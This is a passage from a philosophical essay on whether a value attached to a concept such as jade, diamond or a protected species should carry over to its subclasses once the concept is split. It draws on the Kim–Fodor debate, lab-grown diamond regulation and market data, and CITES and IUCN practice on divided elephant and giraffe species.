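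His proof uses letters, but the same argument works with emeralds and ravens. Suppose people have examined many emeralds and found them all green. Each one is also a green member of the class "emeralds or ravens". The claim that everything in that class is green implies that all ravens are green. If the observations supported the first claim, they would therefore also support the second, which is false, even though no one had looked at a raven.

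Kim doesn't discuss value, but the union rule can be abused in the same way. Suppose someone values emeralds at 10. If we could treat "emeralds or gravel" as the kind she values, the rule would make gravel worth 10 too. The rule avoids this result only because it applies to concepts the valuer actually held, and nobody has valued emeralds-or-gravel. People did hold the concept of jade, but a collector who has owned only jadeite should still handle some nephrite before deciding what it is worth to her.

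Kim's real target is the *functionalist* view that pain is whatever state plays a certain role, specified by its typical causes and effects. One physical state might play that role in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, which philosophers call *multiple realization*. On the functionalist view, being in pain consists in having some physical property that plays the role. Kim replies that if only three physical properties play it, then having one that does is just having the human property, the reptilian one or the Martian one. Pain is still disjunctive, even though the functionalist's definition doesn't contain the word "or". So even if we knew that sharp pains at random intervals made humans anxious, we shouldn't expect the same of Martians, whose brains are wired differently.

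His opponent, Jerry Fodor, argued in 1974 that sciences such as psychology can have their own laws even though those laws apply to physically different things. In a passage Ruth Millikan quotes in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Fodor says that any two things, however different physically, must share indefinitely many properties, and he asks why some of these shouldn't support laws.

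In *Special sciences*, his reply to Kim, Fodor (1997) distinguishes a functional kind that has several realizations from a mere list. Mousetraps are a functional kind. They may use a spring, a cage or a sheet of glue, and any new design that caught mice would also be a mousetrap. "Jadeite or nephrite" is only a list, and a new mineral can't join it by serving some function. Kim's analogy between pain and jade fails if pain is more like a mousetrap.

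Philosophers still disagree about whether this saves laws about pain. Fodor accuses Kim of wanting to know why there is anything except physics, a question Fodor thinks is impossible to answer. *Why is there anything except physics?*, a summary of the debate, reports that Barry Loewer later took up the question and argued that we can have all the explanation we need without laws independent of physics. Millikan doubts that a single science could cover every realization of a functional property. She thinks human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be different sciences.

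### What the dispute implies for value

We can apply Kim and Fodor's distinction to what we value, though neither was writing about that. Someone with mice in her kitchen values mousetraps because they catch mice. When she learns that some are spring traps and others are glue traps, both kinds keep their value, since anything that counts as a mousetrap does what she wants. Millikan points out that a truth we can derive from the definition of a functional kind isn't a scientific law. "Mousetraps catch mice" is such a truth. It is of no interest to science, but it is enough for someone who only wants to catch mice.

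The definition guarantees only that every subclass performs the function. Ibuprofen and morphine both relieve pain, so someone who values painkillers for the relief has a reason to value both. But years of taking ibuprofen safely don't show that morphine isn't addictive. If safety was part of why she valued painkillers, she needs separate evidence about each drug, as Kim would expect.

Jade isn't a functional kind, but it can still meet the shared-ground condition. Millikan says that jadeite and nephrite have many properties in common, but that each has them "for its own reasons". For a scientist this is a serious defect, because without a common reason, tests on one mineral don't support conclusions about the other. A collector who wants beauty has less to worry about. If both stones are beautiful, she gets what she wants from both, even if the resemblance is a coincidence. (For toughness,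 Millikan's claim seems too strong, since interlocking crystals explain it in both minerals.)

A kind can also pass Kim's test but fail the condition. Emeralds are alike wherever they come from, so we can learn about African emeralds by studying Colombian ones. But a woman who wants an emerald from the Colombian mine where her grandfather worked has no reason to value an African one. So whether a concept is projectible doesn't settle whether its subclasses should keep their value.

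Coincidence creates extra work for the valuer, who has to examine each subclass separately. The collector has little extra work, because each mineral is projectible on its own, and a few pieces of nephrite will give her a fair idea of the rest. She would need even less evidence if something kept the ground present in both minerals. Molina Marchese (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and Disjunction for the Special Sciences*, explores whether some disjunctive properties count as natural kinds because they form *homeostatic property clusters*, groups of properties that occur together because some make the others more likely or because an underlying process maintains them. The way buyers select stones could be such a process for jade, though it would maintain only the qualities that buyers can detect.

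### What would you have valued if you had always known?

If the collector can't say why she loves jade, she could try Yudkowsky's thought experiment and imagine what she would have valued if she had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told her to panic about it. He thinks that someone who had always known that heat is disordered kinetic energy would probably have valued it anyway, so the discovery is no reason to stop valuing it.

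To apply this to jade, the collector can imagine that every piece she was ever offered was labelled "jadeite" or "nephrite", and ask whether she would still have bought the white cup in her first year or paid as much for the green bangle. If she thinks she would have bought the same things at the same prices, the distinction didn't matter to her, and both minerals keep their value. If she would have filled the cabinet with jadeite instead, she had a preference for it that she didn't notice because both minerals were called jade.

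Her cabinet is a partial check on her answers. If only a tenth of what the dealers stocked was jadeite, but half of what she bought was, then she was probably responding to something in jadeite before she knew it was a separate mineral.

The test can also distinguish a value that depended on a mistake from one that the person merely held at the same time. Yudkowsky describes Alice, who believes in private property but becomes troubled when she considers that property is made of atoms, and that her body is always exchanging atoms with the air. He doesn't apply the test to her, but she would probably have believed in private property even if she had always known about atoms. He also considers someone who thinks that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God. That person would probably never have adopted this theory of goodness without believing in God.

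The main objection is that people can grow up knowing the same fact and still come to value different things. Yudkowsky partly concedes this by adding the condition that nobody tells you to panic, which would be unnecessary if upbringing made no difference. The history of jade in China also supports the objection. Within Ji Yun's lifetime, buyers went from barely accepting jadeite to prizing it above nephrite, although neither generation thought the two stones were the same. If the collector imagines growing up in the earlier generation, she may conclude that only nephrite matters, but she would learn to prefer jadeite in the later one. Similarly, most people today grow up knowing that minds depend on brains with many parts, and they still disagree about chimpanzees.

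She could try to keep everything else in her life the same and change only the labels. But the labels would have led dealers to charge different prices for the two stones, and her friends to form opinions about which was the proper jade. Over thirty years, these influences could have given her different tastes.

A better version of the test would change her knowledge as late as possible. For each bowl, she can imagine that, just before she paid, the dealer told her which mineral it was. She then keeps the tastes she really had at the time, which the imagined upbringing could have replaced. This version is less useful for values people absorb in early childhood, because there is no later moment of choice to go back to.

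Even a clear answer may not settle what to value now. Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped produce opposition to slavery, and suggests that people may have come to believe in equal rights partly through mistaken beliefs about souls. Someone who shares his view of souls might conclude that he would never have believed in equal rights if he had always held that view. Hardly anyone would take that as a reason to stop believing in them. Likewise, if the collector decides that she would never have bought nephrite had she known what it was, she has learned something about how her collection began, but she may still have grown fond of the nephrite bowls in the thirty years since.

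## When does it give value to things the valuer never cared about?

A collector who has only ever owned jadeite can't look at her own nephrite bowls and ask whether she is fond of them, as a collector who has lived with nephrite for thirty years can.

Before the split, a collector might have handled nephrite and valued it, handled it and found it worthless (if every bowl she saw no value in turned out to be nephrite), or never considered it. The union rule assigns nephrite a value of 10 in all three cases, so it treats a stone she has never considered as one she already values.

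If a collector has never considered nephrite, the rule assigns her a judgment she hasn't made, which is a different mistake from overriding her judgment that nephrite is worthless. It is harder to detect, though it may seem milder because the assigned judgment could be right. A collector who dislikes nephrite will send back a crate of it, but one who has never considered it may well keep the crate because it is labelled "jade" and she has always liked jade. Her old letters won't reveal the mistake either, since everything she wrote about jade is consistent both with loving nephrite and with not caring for it.

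Treating a subclass as worthless because the valuer never considered it would be no better. Someone who has never tasted a mango doesn't dislike mangoes. The sensible response is usually to find out whether the valuer would value the subclass, but the union rule gives it the old value without checking. When the subclass lacks what the valuer valued, giving it the old value is *over-extension*.

### A value learned from one subclass

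Kim's story about the records, in which every piece of jade that anyone had examined was jadeite, may sound like a freak accident. On a smaller scale it is quite ordinary. Suppose a tenth of all pieces are jadeite, and a valuer has handled 20 pieces picked at random. The chance that she has never met jadeite is:

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

So about one such valuer in eight learned what "jade" was worth from nephrite alone. Another 27% have handled exactly one piece of jadeite, which is little evidence for judging the mineral. A valuer would have to handle 29 random pieces to bring the chance of missing jadeite below 5%.

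Hardly anyone collects at random, and buying locally makes it much more likely that a collector has never met jadeite. Suppose her 20 pieces came from four dealers, each of whom stocks only one of the minerals, and that one dealer in ten stocks jadeite. The chance that she has never met it is 0.9 to the power 4, or 66%. If she bought everything from one dealer, the chance is 90%, and buying another hundred pieces from him wouldn't reduce it. Chinese buyers before the Burmese trade were in this position, since practically all the jade they could get was nephrite.

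In such a case the old value was the value of nephrite. Suppose a tenth of the jade she buys is jadeite, nephrite is worth 10 to her, and jadeite turns out to be worth nothing. A random new piece is then worth 9 on average, not 10. She could tolerate that small error as long as jadeite remains a tenth of what she buys, but the error becomes large if jadeite becomes common or somebody goes looking for it on her behalf.

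### Origin, and the redefinition of diamond

She may also have valued the thing for its origin, history or rarity. Handling more samples won't reveal this problem if the subclasses look identical, because they differ in where they came from.

Diamonds are the best real example. Manufacturers can grow diamonds in a laboratory with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones. Like the jadeite that reached China, grown diamonds are a new thing called by an old name, but Chinese buyers could see that jadeite was different from the jade they already had, while diamond buyers can't see whether a stone was grown or mined. Should people value grown diamonds as they valued diamonds when all of them came out of the ground?

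Until 2018, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, defined a diamond as a *natural* mineral in its guidance for jewellers. The *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) dropped "natural" and defines a diamond as "a mineral consisting essentially of pure carbon crystallized in the isometric system", with a stated hardness, density and refractive index. The Commission reasoned that laboratory-grown stones with essentially the same properties as mined diamonds are also diamonds.

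This extends only the name, though it resembles the union rule. A seller who calls a grown diamond "cultured" must still make clear that it wasn't mined, so the buyer learns which subclass she is getting and can decide whether she minds.

Under the same document, human involvement disqualifies a pearl, though not a diamond. It defines a pearl as something that forms in a mollusc without human involvement, and treats it as deceptive to call a cultured pearl simply a "pearl". India has since adopted a similar rule for diamonds. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India's New Rule*, the Indian standard reserves the bare word "diamond" for natural stones, and sellers of laboratory-grown stones must write "laboratory grown diamond" or "laboratory created diamond" in full. An American and an Indian shopper may see different names for the same stone, but both can find out where it came from.

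The Commission's guidance on platinum comes close to a test of shared ground. Sellers of certain alloys that are at least half but less than 85% platinum must disclose the full composition. They must also warn that the piece may lack the properties of traditional platinum, unless they have good scientific evidence that it doesn't differ materially in durability, lustre, scratch resistance or anything else that matters to buyers. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, whereas the union rule extends a value to every subclass without requiring proof that the subclass has what the valuer cared about.

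There is some evidence that origin mattered to many diamond buyers. Rubel & Ménasché's *Consumers view natural, lab-grown diamonds differently, says De Beers* reports a poll of 5,000 Americans for De Beers, the mining company. In it, 60% associated natural diamonds with being "authentic", and 6% said the same of lab-grown ones. For "romantic", the figures were 41% and 6%. JCK's *Survey Casts Doubt on the 'Realness' of Lab-Grown Diamonds* describes another survey from the mined-diamond industry. Of the respondents who considered lab-grown stones unreal, 79% said this was because they were "not natural or factory made".

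Both sponsors sell mined diamonds, so we shouldn't rely on the exact figures. *Can a Girl's Best Friend be Born in a Lab?* provides independent support from experiments comparing mined and laboratory-created diamonds, with an online sample and MBA students. The paper argues that people resist a new way of making a product more strongly when the product is part of a social ritual, even if the quality is no lower. Married women in the online experiment significantly preferred mined stones for at least some uses. If the paper's argument is right, a person could value the two kinds equally in a pair of earrings but unequally in an engagement ring, and a single number for "diamond" would be wrong for her even before we consider subclasses.

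### Why did GIA stop using the same grades?

GIA developed its colour and clarity scales for natural diamonds in the 1940s. In August 2020 it announced that lab-grown diamonds would get the same specific colour and clarity grades as natural ones. National Jeweler reports that GIA cited the growing acceptance of lab-grown diamonds "as a distinct category", which seems an odd reason to treat the two alike.

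Five years later, GIA announced in *Change reflects narrow color and clarity range of the manufactured product* (2025) that it would stop giving grown diamonds the grades it uses for natural ones. It would instead label a stone "premium" or "standard", based on its colour, clarity and finish together, and give neither label to a stone below the minimum.

GIA gave two reasons. More than 95% of the grown diamonds entering the market fall into a very narrow range of colour and clarity, so the scale no longer separates them. GIA also wanted to help consumers understand how grown and natural diamonds differ in origin.

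The narrow range is a good reason to use fewer grades, but it doesn't require a separate vocabulary. If a mine produced only nearly colourless stones, GIA could still grade each one on the old scale. The worry about origin explains the new words better. When stones share a scale, shoppers may think that two with the same grade are worth the same, and someone who cares about origin would be wrong to think so. The Commission extended the name to grown stones, and seven years later GIA stopped grading them on a scale that made them look interchangeable with mined ones. Neither decision shows what anyone should value, but together they show that a concept can cover a subclass for one purpose and exclude it for another.

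### Cheap newcomers in an open class

Jade has only a few subclasses, all of which already exist in nature, whereas anyone with the right equipment can add to what counts as "diamond" under the 2018 definition. If everything that counts has the old value, however it was made, people have a reason to produce whatever meets the definition most cheaply.

*Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (Randall 2026) compares two stones of equivalent specifications. The lab-grown one costs around 450 dollars and the mined one 2,800 to 3,200. Suppose a buyer with 3,000 dollars follows the union rule and values each diamond at 10, whether mined or grown. She can buy one mined stone or six grown ones. If the values add up, she will choose the grown stones, which she counts as worth 60. But if she wanted something that formed in the earth over a very long time, she will have spent most of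 her money on stones that didn't.

New members of a class can also change the value of the older ones. Suppose someone values a two-carat diamond ring because few people can afford one. That reason depends on other stones as well as the one in the ring. When large grown diamonds become cheap and onlookers can't tell them from mined ones, the mined ring stops showing that its owner is rich. The union rule would still give both stones the old value, although the reason for it no longer applies to either.

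Jeffay (2026) reports in *Six out of 10 US Engagement Rings are Lab Grown* that the lab-grown share of American engagement rings rose quickly, from 12% in 2019 to 46% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. The figures come from an annual survey by The Knot, a wedding-planning company. The latest, *Real Weddings Study 2026* (2026), drew 10,474 newly married couples from the company's own members, so it may not represent everyone who marries.

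Couples ranked the cut or shape, the setting and the metal as the most important features of a ring, and a grown diamond can have any cut and any setting. Those who bought grown stones got bigger ones for less money. Their stones averaged 2.0 carats, in a ring costing $4,300, compared with 1.6 carats and $7,000 for natural stones. An editor at The Knot, quoted in Fortune (2025), attributes the popularity of grown stones to budget, perceived value and ethical production.

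Buyers therefore seem to have held at least three different values under the same word. Some wanted a large, clear, well-cut stone, and the union rule is right for them. Others wanted a mined stone and still pay several times as much for it. In the 2026 study, 40% of couples said it was specifically important to them that the stone be grown. The rule is wrong for the last two groups because it values mined and grown stones equally, while one group prefers mined stones and the other prefers grown ones.

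### What the prices cannot show

Market prices don't by themselves show how much buyers value diamonds of either kind. Randall gives figures from the trading platform Rapaport, according to which an average one-carat mined diamond cost 8,007 dollars in September 2021 and about 3,898 in September 2026, a fall of 51%. Other measures show a smaller fall. JCK (2026) reports the analyst Edahn Golan's finding that wholesale prices of grown diamonds have dropped 96% since 2018. These falls don't establish that buyers decided grown diamonds are nearly worthless, or that mined ones are worth half what they used to think.

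Neither conclusion follows. Golan notes that the price of grown stones fell while demand stayed strong. Prices were still falling in the second quarter of 2026, by 13% over the year, yet American specialty jewellers sold 24% more grown-diamond jewellery by value. Producers compete with each other and can make the stones very cheaply, so the price mostly reflects what it costs to make one more, much as it does for tap water.

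Mined diamond prices have fallen for several reasons. Financial Express' *Why diamond prices crashed 51%?* (2026) quotes the head of a diamond investment company, who blames a large excess of stock left over from the pandemic years and competition from lab-grown stones. Hindustan Times' *Why diamond prices are crashing and what it means for India* (2026) adds that demand in mainland China has kept falling. Prices of larger and finer mined stones have held up better than those of small commercial ones, which is consistent with buyers still valuing rarity but doesn't show how much of the fall came from people changing their minds about diamonds.

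Someone who knows about the 450-dollar stone and still pays 2,800 dollars for its mined equivalent must value the difference at 2,350 dollars or more, whether for the stone's origin or because she expects it to resell better. Someone who buys the grown stone values the difference at less than that, but she might still have paid an extra thousand dollars for a mined one. Most of the buyers in the 61% share may therefore prefer mined diamonds at equal prices, in which case they haven't extended the full old value to grown stones.

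About 70% of people in the De Beers poll said they wouldn't pay more than 1,000 dollars for a piece of grown-diamond jewellery, but couples in The Knot's survey paid more than four times that on average. The two surveys covered different people, and people may spend more on an engagement ring than on other jewellery. Even so, the gap is a reason not to treat either answer as a direct measure of what someone values.

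### Acting on the value changes the mix

If jade has been worth an average of 10 a piece to the collector, valuing every piece at 10 will give about the right total over many purchases, even when the two minerals aren't equally good. This works only while the proportions of the two minerals stay the same.

Suppose nephrite is worth 11 to her and jadeite 1. These values satisfy the averaging condition when 90% of the stock is nephrite. If that share falls to 10%, a piece is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 on average, but the union rule still gives 10. The rule can also undervalue a piece. If nephrite is worth 9 and jadeite 19, the original average is again 10, but after the same change it is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.

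| Share of nephrite | Union rule | True average if values are 11 and 1 | True average if values are 9 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 18 |

The pattern has a simple formula. If nephrite is worth n, jadeite is worth j and the current share of nephrite is p, the rule overstates the value of an average piece by:

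$$(0.9 - p)(n - j)$$

A negative result means the rule understates the value. The error is zero if the mix is still 90% or if she values the minerals equally. Otherwise, it is proportional to both the change in the mix and the difference in how much she values the two minerals. So the rule can work for decades and then fail badly because the mix has changed, even if nobody's taste has.

Mixes do change in practice. Hindustan Times reports that the average price De Beers received for rough diamonds fell 32% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from 155 to 105 dollars a carat. Its price index fell by only 16%, which alone would have lowered the average to about 130 dollars. The rest of the drop came largely from selling a higher proportion of lower-value stones. Someone who read the average as the value of a typical De Beers stone would have thought each stone had lost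 about a third of its price.

The mix is especially likely to change when someone acts on the union rule. Suppose the collector gives an agent a budget of 1,000 to buy jade and tells him that a piece of either mineral is worth 10 to her. Nephrite costs 100 a piece and jadeite 50, so he buys 20 pieces of jadeite. Under the rule, they are worth 200 to her, while the 10 pieces of nephrite he could have bought would be worth only 100. But if she actually values nephrite at 11 and jadeite at 1, the jadeite is worth only 20 to her and the nephrite would have been worth 110. He would do the same again next year, and dealers who noticed would stock more jadeite.

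The undervaluing case is less dramatic but just as easy to produce. Suppose a piece of jadeite costs 60 and is worth 19 to the valuer, while a piece of nephrite costs 50 and is worth 9 to her. Her agent buys 20 pieces of nephrite, worth 180 to her, when he could have bought 16 pieces of jadeite, worth 304. She misses out on the better stone because, under the rule, he sees nothing to gain from choosing it.

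In both cases the agent followed his instructions. An average that was accurate for pieces she came across by chance isn't accurate for pieces someone selects because they are cheap. The more freely he can choose and the more money he has, the further the mix of pieces will move from the one in which she learned the value.

### Could the spread of value be growth?

A defender of the union rule has a good reply, which is that people often come to value new things for good reasons. Chinese buyers accepted jadeite after initial reluctance, and few would say they were wrong to. If everyone had refused to value anything they hadn't valued before, nobody would have found out what was good about it. On this view, the rule provisionally treats a new subclass as valuable, because sometimes the valuer never cared about it only because she hadn't yet had the chance.

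The diamond surveys offer some support. National Jeweler reports that the share of The Knot's respondents who said it was important that their stone be natural fell from 42% in 2019 to 34% in 2021. It would be patronising to insist that people who now prefer grown diamonds are mistaken about what diamonds are for. Marketing encouraged the old attachment to mined stones too. SBS News' *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026) calls the story behind it "one of the world's most enduring marketing stories". So we can't dismiss the new preference merely because sellers encouraged it without dismissing the old one too.

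But the reply works for people who tried the newcomer and liked it, while the union rule assigns the full value before anyone has tried it. If a collector handles nephrite for a year and finds that she loves it, her experience supports the value, and the rule matched it by chance. If nephrite bores her, the defender has to let her lower the value, which means giving up the rule and asking the valuer instead.

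The most useful sign that a value has grown is that the valuer could have rejected the new kind. If she knew it was different, had a real chance to turn it down and took it anyway, her choice is evidence that her value now includes it. Diamond buyers have that chance when sellers disclose which stones are lab-grown, and a sizeable minority turn those stones down. If nobody told a buyer that there were two kinds, her satisfaction shows only that she didn't notice the difference.

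It also helps if she can point to something she values in the new subclass. This may be the reason she already had, such as brilliance, or a new one, such as ethical production. For people who care about ethical production, grown diamonds have a value of their own, which could be higher or lower than that of mined diamonds. Valuing them for a new reason counts as growth, but it doesn't support the number the union rule assigned.

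Extending a value to a new subclass looks more like an error when it rests on a false belief about that subclass. Someone who bought a lab-grown diamond in 2018 expecting it to hold its price has reason to regret it, since wholesale prices have fallen 96%. A buyer who chose the same stone because it was large and bright still has what she paid for. We couldn't tell the two buyers apart from the purchase alone, so we would have to ask why they bought the stone or wait to see whether they regretted it when prices fell.

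Survey trends can't show which of these has happened on a large scale. The couples who married in 2021 weren't the couples who married in 2019, so the fall from 42% to 34% may reflect a change in who was marrying rather than in how anyone saw diamonds. It would be more informative to ask couples who chose a lab-grown stone which one they would have picked at the same price. Those who would have picked the mined one accepted a substitute, perhaps very sensibly, but they haven't come to value the two alike, and it would be a mistake to record them as indifferent.

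## Does the value of a whole class pass undivided to each of its subclasses?

The collector's 10 was the value of one piece of jade, and a diamond buyer also values stones one at a time. But the collector would also be sorry if the world held less jade, and she may care in particular that it never disappears. The union rule is ambiguous about the value she places on jade as a whole.

A kind's *member value* is the worth of a single item of that kind, and its *class value* is the worth of the kind existing at all. Suppose there are 1,000 pieces of jade, each worth 10 to someone, for a total of 10,000. If 900 turn out to be nephrite and 100 jadeite, extending the member value to both kinds gives 9,000 for the nephrite and 1,000 for the jadeite, so the total is the same.

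Now suppose the survival of jade is worth 100 to her, however many pieces there are. If every subclass keeps the old value, the survival of nephrite is worth 100 and so is the survival of jadeite. The total has doubled, although she has only learned from a mineralogist that jade is two minerals.

### Copy, divide or re-derive

She can copy the 100 to each mineral, as the rule literally requires, or divide it, perhaps giving 50 to each. She can also re-derive the value by asking why she wanted jade to survive and how well each mineral satisfies that reason.

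De Blanc's method of translating new states into old ones gives yet another result. Her old ontology had only two relevant states, one with jade and one without. A world with only jadeite still contains jade, so it translates to the first state and is worth the full 100.

| What survives | Translate | Copy | Divide equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both minerals | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Jadeite only | 100 | 100 | 50 |
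| Nephrite only | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the copy column is twice the one beside it in the divide column, so copying and dividing lead to the same decisions when she is choosing only among kinds of jade. They can lead to different decisions when she is choosing between jade and something else. If she had to choose between saving both minerals and saving the world's last lapis lazuli, whose survival is worth 120 to her, she would save the jade after copying and the lapis after dividing. Under translation she would also save the lapis, and she wouldn't mind losing one of the minerals as long as the other survived.

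Dividing the value keeps the total fixed, which seems right if nothing in the world has changed, but she needs a way to choose the shares. If she splits the value equally at each discovery, the shares depend on the order of the discoveries, and it is hard to see why that order should matter. If she learns about nephrite and jadeite first, and later that some of her jadeite is omphacite, nephrite gets half the value and the other two get a quarter each. If she learns about all three at once, each gets a third.

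Re-deriving avoids both problems, but only if she knows why she values jade. If she wants the craft of jade carving to continue, either mineral will do, and the translated values are right. If she cares about the stone of ancient Chinese ritual, nephrite should get the 100 and jadeite nothing. If she values variety in nature, she has learned that there was more of it than she thought, so a total above 100 is reasonable. Doubling the total would still be too much if the two minerals are so similar that the second adds less variety than the first.

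### What happens to a protected species when taxonomists divide it?

Governments regularly have to deal with concept splits because biologists keep dividing species that the law already protects. The clearest official rule comes from CITES, the international convention on trade in endangered species. It bars most commercial trade in wild specimens of Appendix I species and requires permits for trade in those of Appendix II species. For both appendices, according to CITES's *Nomenclature of Appendix-III listings* (2025), the practice is to keep the new species in the appendix of its "parent" under its new name.

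CITES's *Resolution Conf. 12.11 (Rev. CoP19)* contains a rule close to the union rule. Under it, adopting a new checklist of names doesn't by itself change the status of anything. If a taxonomic change would add species to a listing or drop listed ones, the member countries should consider an amendment to preserve the listing's "original intent".

But CITES mostly copies member value. A ban on trade in tusks applies to each tusk, so extending it to both new species when one is split covers the same animals as before. If a country instead had a quota of 100 exported tusks a year for one species, copying that number to two species would allow 200. CITES requires countries to set export quotas species by species, so somebody has to work out new numbers after a split.

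African elephants illustrate the practice. Biologists now generally recognise two species, the savannah elephant (*Loxodonta africana*) and the forest elephant (*Loxodonta cyclotis*), but CITES had listed both as *Loxodonta africana*. CITES's *Taxonomy and nomenclature of African elephants (Loxodonta spp.)* (2025) described three ways to update the listing, which were to name each species, name only the genus, or combine the two. Supporters of separate names argued that the species face different threats. Supporters of the genus name thought it would best preserve the original intent and be easier to administer. The CITES secretariat concluded that none of the three would change the scope of protection, so none needed a formal amendment.

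In December 2025 the member countries chose a version of the combination, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). Appendix I now covers the whole genus, except for the savannah elephants of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, which remain in Appendix II. The secretariat had advised against requiring countries to report ivory seizures by species, because the two kinds of ivory are hard to tell apart. That difficulty is a practical argument for copying, since it would keep customs officers from applying different rules to each species' tusks.

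Copying the value to each subclass also removes an incentive to manipulate the classification. If a newly separated species automatically lost its protection, a trader could escape the rules by persuading taxonomists to split the species he dealt in. CITES raises this worry about Appendix III, which lists species that one country has asked others to help it control.

CITES decided that it couldn't just copy an Appendix III listing to each new species when a listed species is split. If one country lists a widespread species and taxonomists later divide it into two, one of the two may not live in that country. If that species kept the listing, there might be no country where it lives that could withdraw or change the listing. The nomenclature specialists proposed telling the listing country about the split and encouraging it to revise its own entry, and the member countries adopted an amended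 version of this in December 2025. CITES consults the country that assigned the value because the listing expresses that country's wishes and the country can still be asked.

American law is less explicit, but seems to have the same default as Appendices I and II. *Endangered and threatened wildlife and plants technical corrections for seven species* explains that federal regulations direct officials to use the most recently accepted scientific name for any species they have determined to be endangered or threatened. Officials apply the name to a species they have already listed, so a split shouldn't by itself remove protection from animals that already had it. Removing a species from the list takes a separate decision about the threats it faces.

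Even name changes can be contentious. In February 2023 the government revised the taxonomy of 62 listed species in a single rule. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Technical Corrections* records that the government then withdrew the change for one of them, the Hawaiian hoary bat, after receiving comments about research on the bat's classification.

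### Assessing each new species afresh

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) takes a different approach in its Red List, which sorts species by their risk of extinction. From lowest to highest risk, the main categories for living wild species are Least Concern, Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered. IUCN re-derives the category for a new species by applying the same criteria to that species' own numbers, range and rate of decline, rather than giving it the category of its parent species.

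*African forest and savannah elephants treated as separate species* announced that IUCN's elephant specialists would recognise the split in the 2021 Red List. IUCN had previously treated African elephants as one species and listed it as Vulnerable. In March 2021 it listed the savannah elephant as Endangered and the forest elephant as Critically Endangered. It estimated that savannah elephants had declined by at least 60% over 50 years and forest elephants by more than 86% over 31 years. A 2016 estimate put their combined population at about 415,000.

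If IUCN had copied the old category, both species would have been Vulnerable, and the forest elephant's much faster decline would have been harder to see. But the split can't explain the whole change. Newer data must also have contributed, because the old assessment was more than a decade old and both species were placed in a worse category than the undivided species had been.

Giraffes are a more recent case. In 2016 IUCN moved the giraffe, as a single species, from Least Concern to Vulnerable. The Namibia Economist's *Three giraffe subspecies critically endangered* (2016) reports that numbers had fallen from about 160,000 in 1985 to 97,000 in 2015. In August 2025 IUCN recognised four species. The table uses population estimates from Entrevue's *Afrique : les girafes disparaissent de certaines régions* and the categories that the Giraffe Conservation Foundation, in *Giraffe Conservation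 Status*, expected from the new assessments.

| Species | Population | Share of all giraffes | Expected category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | 68,800 | 49% | Least Concern |
| Masai | 43,900 | 31% | Vulnerable |
| Reticulated | 20,900 | 15% | Endangered |
| Northern | 7,000 | 5% | Endangered |

Someone who values each giraffe equally needn't change anything when one species is reclassified as four, because the number of giraffes stays the same. But someone who gave the survival of "the giraffe" a class value of 100 has to decide how to assign that value to the four species. Copying it to each species gives a total of 400. Dividing it by population gives 49 to the southern giraffe and only 5 to the northern one, which is in much greater danger. Dividing it equally gives each species 25, so the average northern giraffe carries about ten times as much of the class value as the average southern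 one.

A Red List category measures how likely a species is to disappear, not how bad that would be, so it isn't a value. A conservation group needs to consider both. If it values the survival of all four giraffe species equally, it still has good reason to spend more on the northern giraffe, because its money is likely to make more difference there. So people can give each subclass the value they gave the class without treating the subclasses alike in practice.

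CITES still listed giraffes as one species in December 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that South Africa proposed removing the populations of eight southern African countries from Appendix II. Several countries objected that this would make enforcement harder, and the proposal failed. Assessing the southern giraffe on its own would probably weaken the case for restricting trade in it. But customs officers would then need to know which kind of giraffe a piece of bone or hide came from.

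### The case for splitting

A single figure for a mixed class can hide the loss of a rare subclass. If every northern giraffe died, the total number of giraffes would fall by only 5%, and a few years of growth among southern giraffes would make up the difference. IFAW's *How new science is changing giraffe conservation* argues that healthy southern populations did mask steep declines in the other three species. Michael Brown, who led IUCN's assessment of giraffe taxonomy, similarly says in TRT World's *Africa's giraffes aren't all the same* that lumping giraffes together "muddies the narrative".

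IFAW is an advocacy group, and its account leaves out earlier assessments of giraffe subspecies. According to the Giraffe Conservation Foundation, IUCN had already assessed most subspecies separately before it recognised four species. It had rated the Kordofan and Nubian giraffes, both now subspecies of the northern giraffe, as Critically Endangered. Counting the populations separately revealed the danger, and conservationists can do that without calling each one a species.

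Classifying the four kinds of giraffe as separate species may still affect funding and law. According to Conservation Namibia's *The State of Giraffe in 2025*, funding and international policy should be able to focus on each species' needs for the first time. It is too early to judge whether that has made a difference. In July 2026, Rações's *Três das quatro espécies de girafas estão a recuperar, mas ameaças persistem* reported that three of the four species were recovering and that the improvement was attributed to effective conservation. But such a recovery must have begun well before August 2025, and Entrevue notes that better counting explains part of the recent increases.

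### Taxonomic inflation

If every new species gets full protection, people who want more protection have a reason to favour splitting species. Nick Isaac, James Mallet and Georgina Mace raised a related concern in *Taxonomic inflation* (2004), arguing that the number of recognised species in some well-studied groups was rising largely because taxonomists were promoting known subspecies to species, rather than finding new animals. They thought this made species counts a less reliable guide to conservation.

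Much of the dispute concerns what a species is. Under the *biological* concept, a species is a group whose members can breed with each other but usually not with outsiders. Under the *phylogenetic* concept, it is roughly the smallest lineage that biologists can consistently tell apart from others. Biologists usually count more species under the phylogenetic concept.

In *The Impact of Species Concept on Biodiversity Studies* (2004), Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues collected published cases in which biologists had classified the same organisms under both a phylogenetic species concept and another one. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. Agapow and colleagues also estimated that widespread use of the phylogenetic concept could raise the cost of recovering every species on the American endangered list from about $4.6 billion to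 $7.6 billion.

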